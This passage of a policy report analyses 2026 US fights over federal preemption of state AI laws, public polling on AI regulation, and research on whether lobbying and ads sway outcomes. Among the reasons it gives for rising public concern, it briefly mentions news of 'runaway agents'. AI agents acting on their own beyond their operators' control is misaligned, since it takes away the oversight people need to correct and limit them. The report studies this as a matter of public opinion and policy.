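These events made members more willing to restrain developers, but they didn't make preemption unacceptable, and some senators apparently saw fear of AI as a reason to put the federal government in charge. In mid-September, while the incidents were all over the news, Senate negotiators were working on a text that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the same text would have overridden state AI laws.

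The election best explains the timing of the last change. Before November, Trahan needed Republicans to move any bill, and she could offer them preemption. Afterward, her party was about to take control of the House, and many of its members had rejected the June draft. She had less reason to make concessions for Republican votes in committee and more reason to satisfy her own party. She may also have been moving in that direction already, after months of pressure from advocates at home and in Washington. No public statement from her shows how much each mattered.

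The election therefore seems to have given power to people who already opposed preemption, and it may not have changed anyone's mind. Few of the voters who produced that majority were probably thinking about Section 9 of H.R. 9925. If Republicans had kept the House, the demand in the advocates' September 16 letter would have had much less chance of being met.

### Why none of these bills is close to passing

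H.R. 9925 expires, like every other unpassed bill, when the old Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats had worried that Republicans would use the weeks after the election to push through a bill of their own, perhaps one that John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating. In October those talks were still far from a deal, according to Hashim and Irwin.

The new Congress will be friendlier to a federal floor, but Democrats will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Enough Republicans might support a modest bill on audits and incident reports to pass it, but Schiff's licensing system would be much harder for them to vote for.

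Trump could also veto a bill that left state laws standing, because he has asked for one national standard since 2025. Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. If Democrats had 56 senators and 261 representatives, the most favorable count from election week, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

Trump's position on restraint itself is less predictable. In September he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", then signed a safety accord with the heads of the leading AI companies later that month. By December a White House task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licensing plan as in effect formalizing what the administration already does. Trump might therefore accept some of the duties in these bills while rejecting the floor. He might also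 see no need for a statute, since he can drop rules he imposes himself.

The industry's preferred law, a ceiling, would be even harder to pass. It would have to get through a House run by the party that rejected the June draft within hours, and conservatives like Roy would not all vote for it. If neither side can pass its bill, the three state frontier laws remain law.

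## What polls and political science say about industry money

Public First entered the midterms assuming that most voters already agreed with it and that a fairly small budget could turn that agreement into votes. Polls support the first assumption well, but much less evidence supports the second. Research on lobbying and advertising suggests that money matters more in some kinds of contest than in others.

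### Support for regulation

Polls on AI safety rules are most useful when they mention a tradeoff, because it is easy to support a safeguard that has no downside. In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty percent of adults said it should, including 79% of Republicans, and 9% preferred faster development. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology and so had little reason to tilt the question toward caution. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

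Support for regulation looks weaker when a poll raises the risk of losing to China. In March, Napolitan News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow a country like China to take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict rules for 33%, and 23% were unsure. That 10-point lead is far smaller than Quinnipiac's 77. The questions differ in other ways too, since only Napolitan's mentions "strict" rules, but the China argument was probably the best one Trump and Sacks could have picked.

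The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 seems to have changed few minds about the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) already put the share at 63% in February. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% in an AP-NORC poll published in October.

People can also want rules without trusting those who would write them. In the same Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI and 59% lacked confidence in companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned pollster, let people choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, and 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most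 Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Those results suggest more support for outside auditors than for a powerful new office in the Commerce Department.

### What people think of preemption

Most of the polling on preemption comes from its opponents. Common Sense Media, which campaigned against the 2025 moratorium, surveyed 1,022 voters that year. Its release, *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, reports that 70% of voters, including 68% of Republicans, said Congress should not stop states from regulating AI because that could weaken protections for children online. Including that reason in the question invited agreement. When asked about the provision itself, Republicans opposed it by only 50% to 31%, according to another version of the release, *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws*.

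The Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly opposed preemption, polled voters on it three times in 2025, with samples of 1,000 to 2,000. In November, voters rejected adding preemption to the defense bill by three to one (Institute for Family Studies, *The Artificial Politics of AI*, 2026). The direction of these results is believable because several polls agree, but the size of the majorities is less certain.

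AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters that improved on yes-or-no questions by offering more options. Only 16% wanted to stop states from making AI rules. Half would allow state rules only until Congress acted, and 20% would allow them with no time limit. The institute advocates for safety rules, but this result is awkward for advocates who want federal law to be a permanent floor that states can exceed. The most popular answer is close to the bargain that Brad Carson once called natural, in which states give way after Congress acts. Obernolte and Trahan could have cited it in support of their June draft, which paired a freeze on state laws with federal duties. However, the question did not specify how strong the federal rules would have to be, and advocates rejected the draft largely over the strength of its federal rules.

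So the public clearly opposes a moratorium on state laws with nothing to replace them. It has not clearly taken a side between a federal floor and a federal ceiling, and probably few voters have thought about the difference.

### How much AI matters when people vote

The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states on Election Day (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About four in ten called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). Only about three in ten were left for all other issues, including immigration and health care, so AI cannot have been the main issue for many voters.

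AI was rising quickly from a low base, however. Navigator asks people to pick five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. The share including AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, about level with crime and taxes. The cost of living was at 61%. The share wanting more regulation rose only six points over the whole period, to 66%, so the main change was in how urgent people considered AI. News about runaway agents may explain this, and the campaign itself may have contributed. Axios observed in June that industry spending had made AI more visible to voters.

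Even a small group can decide a close race. If one in ten of the people who put AI in their top five issues would switch candidates over it, they would make up about 2% of the public, too few to stand out in a national survey. But a 2% shift from Lasher to Bores would have changed the result in Manhattan. For that to happen, voters would have to shift in the same direction and know where the candidates stood. Lasher and Bores had both sponsored the RAISE Act, so a voter who cared only about AI rules had little reason to prefer one over the other.

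People often say that AI would affect their vote. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Americans are willing to vote against candidates because of their positions on AI. Such answers probably overstate the effect, because respondents have just been asked about AI, and in an actual election voters also weigh party, prices and the candidates themselves.

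Polls about the money have the same weakness. Public First, a polling firm that is not part of Carson's network, surveyed 2,035 adults in April for Politico's *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). According to TokenPost, respondents were less likely to support a candidate aligned with a group seeking weaker AI rules than one aligned with a group seeking stricter rules. In October, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported that voters in key states objected more to AI money than to AIPAC's. Voters can punish a candidate for taking such help only if they learn who paid for the ads, and most super PAC ads don't make that easy.

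Tech Oversight says Democratic candidates and their allies spent as much as $60 million on ads about AI and the power of technology companies. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue going into Election Day and proposed banning superintelligence. That position evidently did not stop him from winning in a swing state, but he also tied AI to jobs and living costs, and it was a very good year for Democrats.

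### Safety is one worry among several

Someone who fears extinction, a truck driver who expects to lose his job, and a parent who dislikes chatbots may all support "regulation" but want quite different laws.

In a December 2025 poll of 1,800 registered voters for an advocacy group, 69% expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 63% expected it to expose young people to harmful content (Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026)). The poll had voters agree or disagree with each statement, a format that tends to inflate agreement. Navigator instead had people choose their top two concerns. Safety and security came first at 44%, ahead of the economy and harm to society at 35% each. But that category combined scams and cyberattacks with AI threatening humanity, so the 44% is a poor measure of how many people share the AI safety advocates' central fear.

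In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

Data centers are a separate issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 49% opposed new ones in their area and 21% supported them. The AI Policy Institute reports that support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when it offered AI safety standards as an alternative. If that is right, about a third of the people who wanted a ban would have accepted rules on AI instead. The institute wants such rules, so someone who doesn't should repeat the poll. A developer's safety framework is also unlikely to reduce objections to noise and electricity bills.

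### Whether the richer side wins

Famous lobbying scandals are a poor guide to typical lobbying, because people remember the cases where money seems to have won. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing issues at random. They sampled lobbying organizations from federal disclosure reports, then asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had dealt with most recently. The 98 issues ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002, identified 2,221 advocates on 214 sides, and followed each issue for about four years.

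About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure (a correlation of at most about 0.22). "We were all shocked," Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors. Defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of winning.

One reason is that rich and poor groups often end up on the same side. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues describe most sides as mixed in this way in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*. About 40% of the advocates were government officials, who bring votes and authority that money can't directly buy. In the moratorium fight, small nonprofits opposed the ban alongside the Heritage Foundation and seventeen governors, and Senator Cruz was as much an advocate for it as any company lobbyist.

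Money may still help despite this finding. A survey of nearly 800 lobbyists working on 77 issues also found that money alone did not make an organization more successful, but richer groups used certain tactics more, and some of those tactics were associated with success (Democratic Audit's *For lobbyists, money doesn’t buy policy* (2013)). The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, points out that a 40% success rate is impressive in Washington, where almost everything is hard to change. It thinks the winners are often those who can afford to wait for an opening.

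A deeper objection is that existing policy already reflects earlier fights, which wealthy interests may have won, so a group that only defends what it has can be powerful even if it looks passive. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile the Baumgartner study with work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of a few leading interest groups do affect which policies the government adopts. On this view, total spending on the two sides can cancel out while an established top tier of lobbying groups still gets much of what it wants.

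In AI policy, the status quo helps companies when they oppose a federal safety bill and helps advocates when they oppose preemption. By December 2026 neither side had got its main law through Congress, as one would expect from the Baumgartner study. The study also suggests that even a weak state law is worth having, because once it is in force, its opponents have the harder job of removing it.

### Why unity can hurt business

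Mark Smith's book *American Business and Political Power* (2000) finds that when companies all want the same thing, they win less often than their unity would suggest. To identify issues that united business over more than four decades, Smith used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, which generally takes a position only where its members broadly agree. These issues were visible, ideological and partisan, so politicians paid more attention to voters. Companies can do better on narrow questions, such as a tax rule for one industry, because hardly anyone else follows them.

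By that measure, business was fairly united behind the 2025 moratorium, which the Chamber endorsed. The theory fits the moratorium's defeat well but fits the preceding months less well. During those months, the moratorium passed the House and survived the parliamentarian's review while few people outside Washington had heard of it. Opponents may have to make an issue visible themselves. Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, similarly lists skilled opponents and bad publicity among the reasons business loses.

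### What ads can do

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments, in which campaigns contact some voters and leave similar ones alone, and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on candidate choice in a general election was zero. Mother Jones explains that some early ads did move voters, but the effect had worn off by Election Day.

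Kalla and Broockman (2017) did not conclude that campaigning is pointless. HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes* notes that voters are more persuadable in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels give them less guidance. Careful targeting also helps. Kalla and Broockman describe a canvassing group that ran early experiments to find persuadable voters and, in one state, gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than with its usual targeting.

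Television may work somewhat differently. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied contests from president down to state treasurer between 2000 and 2018. They tracked how votes moved as the balance of ads changed, and compared areas on either side of television-market borders, where similar voters see different ads. Ads had an effect at every level, and a much larger one in lower offices than in presidential races, probably because voters know less about candidates for lower offices.

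In presidential races, a lead of 1,000 ads added about 0.2 percentage points of the vote, according to HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?*. At that rate, gaining one point would take a lead of 5,000 ads. An effect that small is hard to tell from zero in an ordinary experiment, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headlines. The gain also depends on the lead over the other side, so if both networks buy 5,000 ads, neither gains a point.

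### What this predicts for AI

The research suggests that the industry will usually lose an open vote on a moratorium on state AI laws, because the change is visible and most voters oppose it. The industry should do better by attaching the moratorium to a bill that has to pass, so that voting no also means giving up something else. House leaders evidently saw this, since they tried a budget bill and then a defense bill. The research gives no reason to expect a large loss, such as the 99–1 vote.

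Outside money should matter most in a crowded primary, where the candidates share a party and many voters barely know them. In Manhattan, though, outside groups spent similar amounts for and against Bores, so much of the effect probably canceled out. Bores needed about two points of the vote to switch from Lasher to him. At the rate for presidential races, that would take a lead of 10,000 ads. It would probably take far fewer in a primary, so a late imbalance could have decided the race.

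The best time to spend is harder to judge. Supporters of Public First argued that early money is worth more because it makes the candidate known. Kalla and Broockman's evidence that the effects of early ads fade suggests the opposite. If so, the late arrival of Bores's allies would be less of a mistake than it looked. But their evidence comes from general elections, and name recognition may last longer than the effect of an attack ad.

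In most general-election races, partisanship should matter more than the AI networks' money. A few million dollars might move a close House contest by about a point, but it wouldn't overcome a statewide swing of several points toward the other party.

Companies should have their best chance of influencing a bill while it is being drafted. Legislators can learn from a poll that voters want safety rules, but few ordinary voters have an opinion on whether the revenue threshold should be $100 million or $500 million, while a company with good lawyers does. The cuts to the California and New York bills fit this prediction, although a governor may have independent reasons for wanting a milder law.

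In a July 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, 43% thought industry-drafted rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public (Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026)). This suspicion restrains a legislator only if someone publicizes the change. Encode and LawAI did so within a day for the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, but few bills get that much scrutiny.

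### Where the evidence runs out

None of these studies is about AI, and apparently no academic study of the AI super PACs exists yet. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, called their spending "a real experiment" in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The Baumgartner team collected its data years before super PACs existed, and its members have asked whether their findings still hold.

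Leading the Future wanted to change politicians' minds, but the research on ads measures their effect on voters. Kalla and Broockman explicitly allow that advertising could affect which positions candidates take.

AI companies also disagree with one another, as Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action show. Smith's theory is about united business, so it applies less to a fight between developers over audits. If one company wins such a fight, adding up both companies' spending would wrongly suggest that the industry as a whole had paid for the result.

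Public records also miss much of the influence. WYSU, citing the watchdog Issue One, reports that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025. If they spent the same in 2026, their two-year total would exceed the $79 million that AI super PACs put into congressional races. But the companies' lobbying reports also cover taxes, chips and other issues, so nobody can tell how much went toward preemption. Baumgartner and colleagues note that many lawyers and engineers who deal with regulators for a company don't have to register as lobbyists. Calls from officials promoting a policy leave even less of a record. Ken Yager told his committee that the White House had called that morning; otherwise, the rewriting of Tennessee's bill might have looked like his own idea.
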